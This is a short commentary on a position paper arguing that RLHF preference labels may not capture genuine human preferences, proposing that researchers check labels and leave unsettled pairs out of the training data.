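Behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion and construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most for AI. They argue that researchers should check whether a label measures a real preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

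If they are right, some labels are neither accurate nor inaccurate, because the person had no preference for the label to match. Collecting more data or modeling the rater's errors wouldn't uncover one. An evaluator would still give each answer a definite score, and an agent would still search for the highest-scoring answers. It would be safer for developers to leave such pairs out of the training data, much as the DeepSeekMath-V2 procedure discards proofs on which its checks conflict, or to record that people have no settled view.
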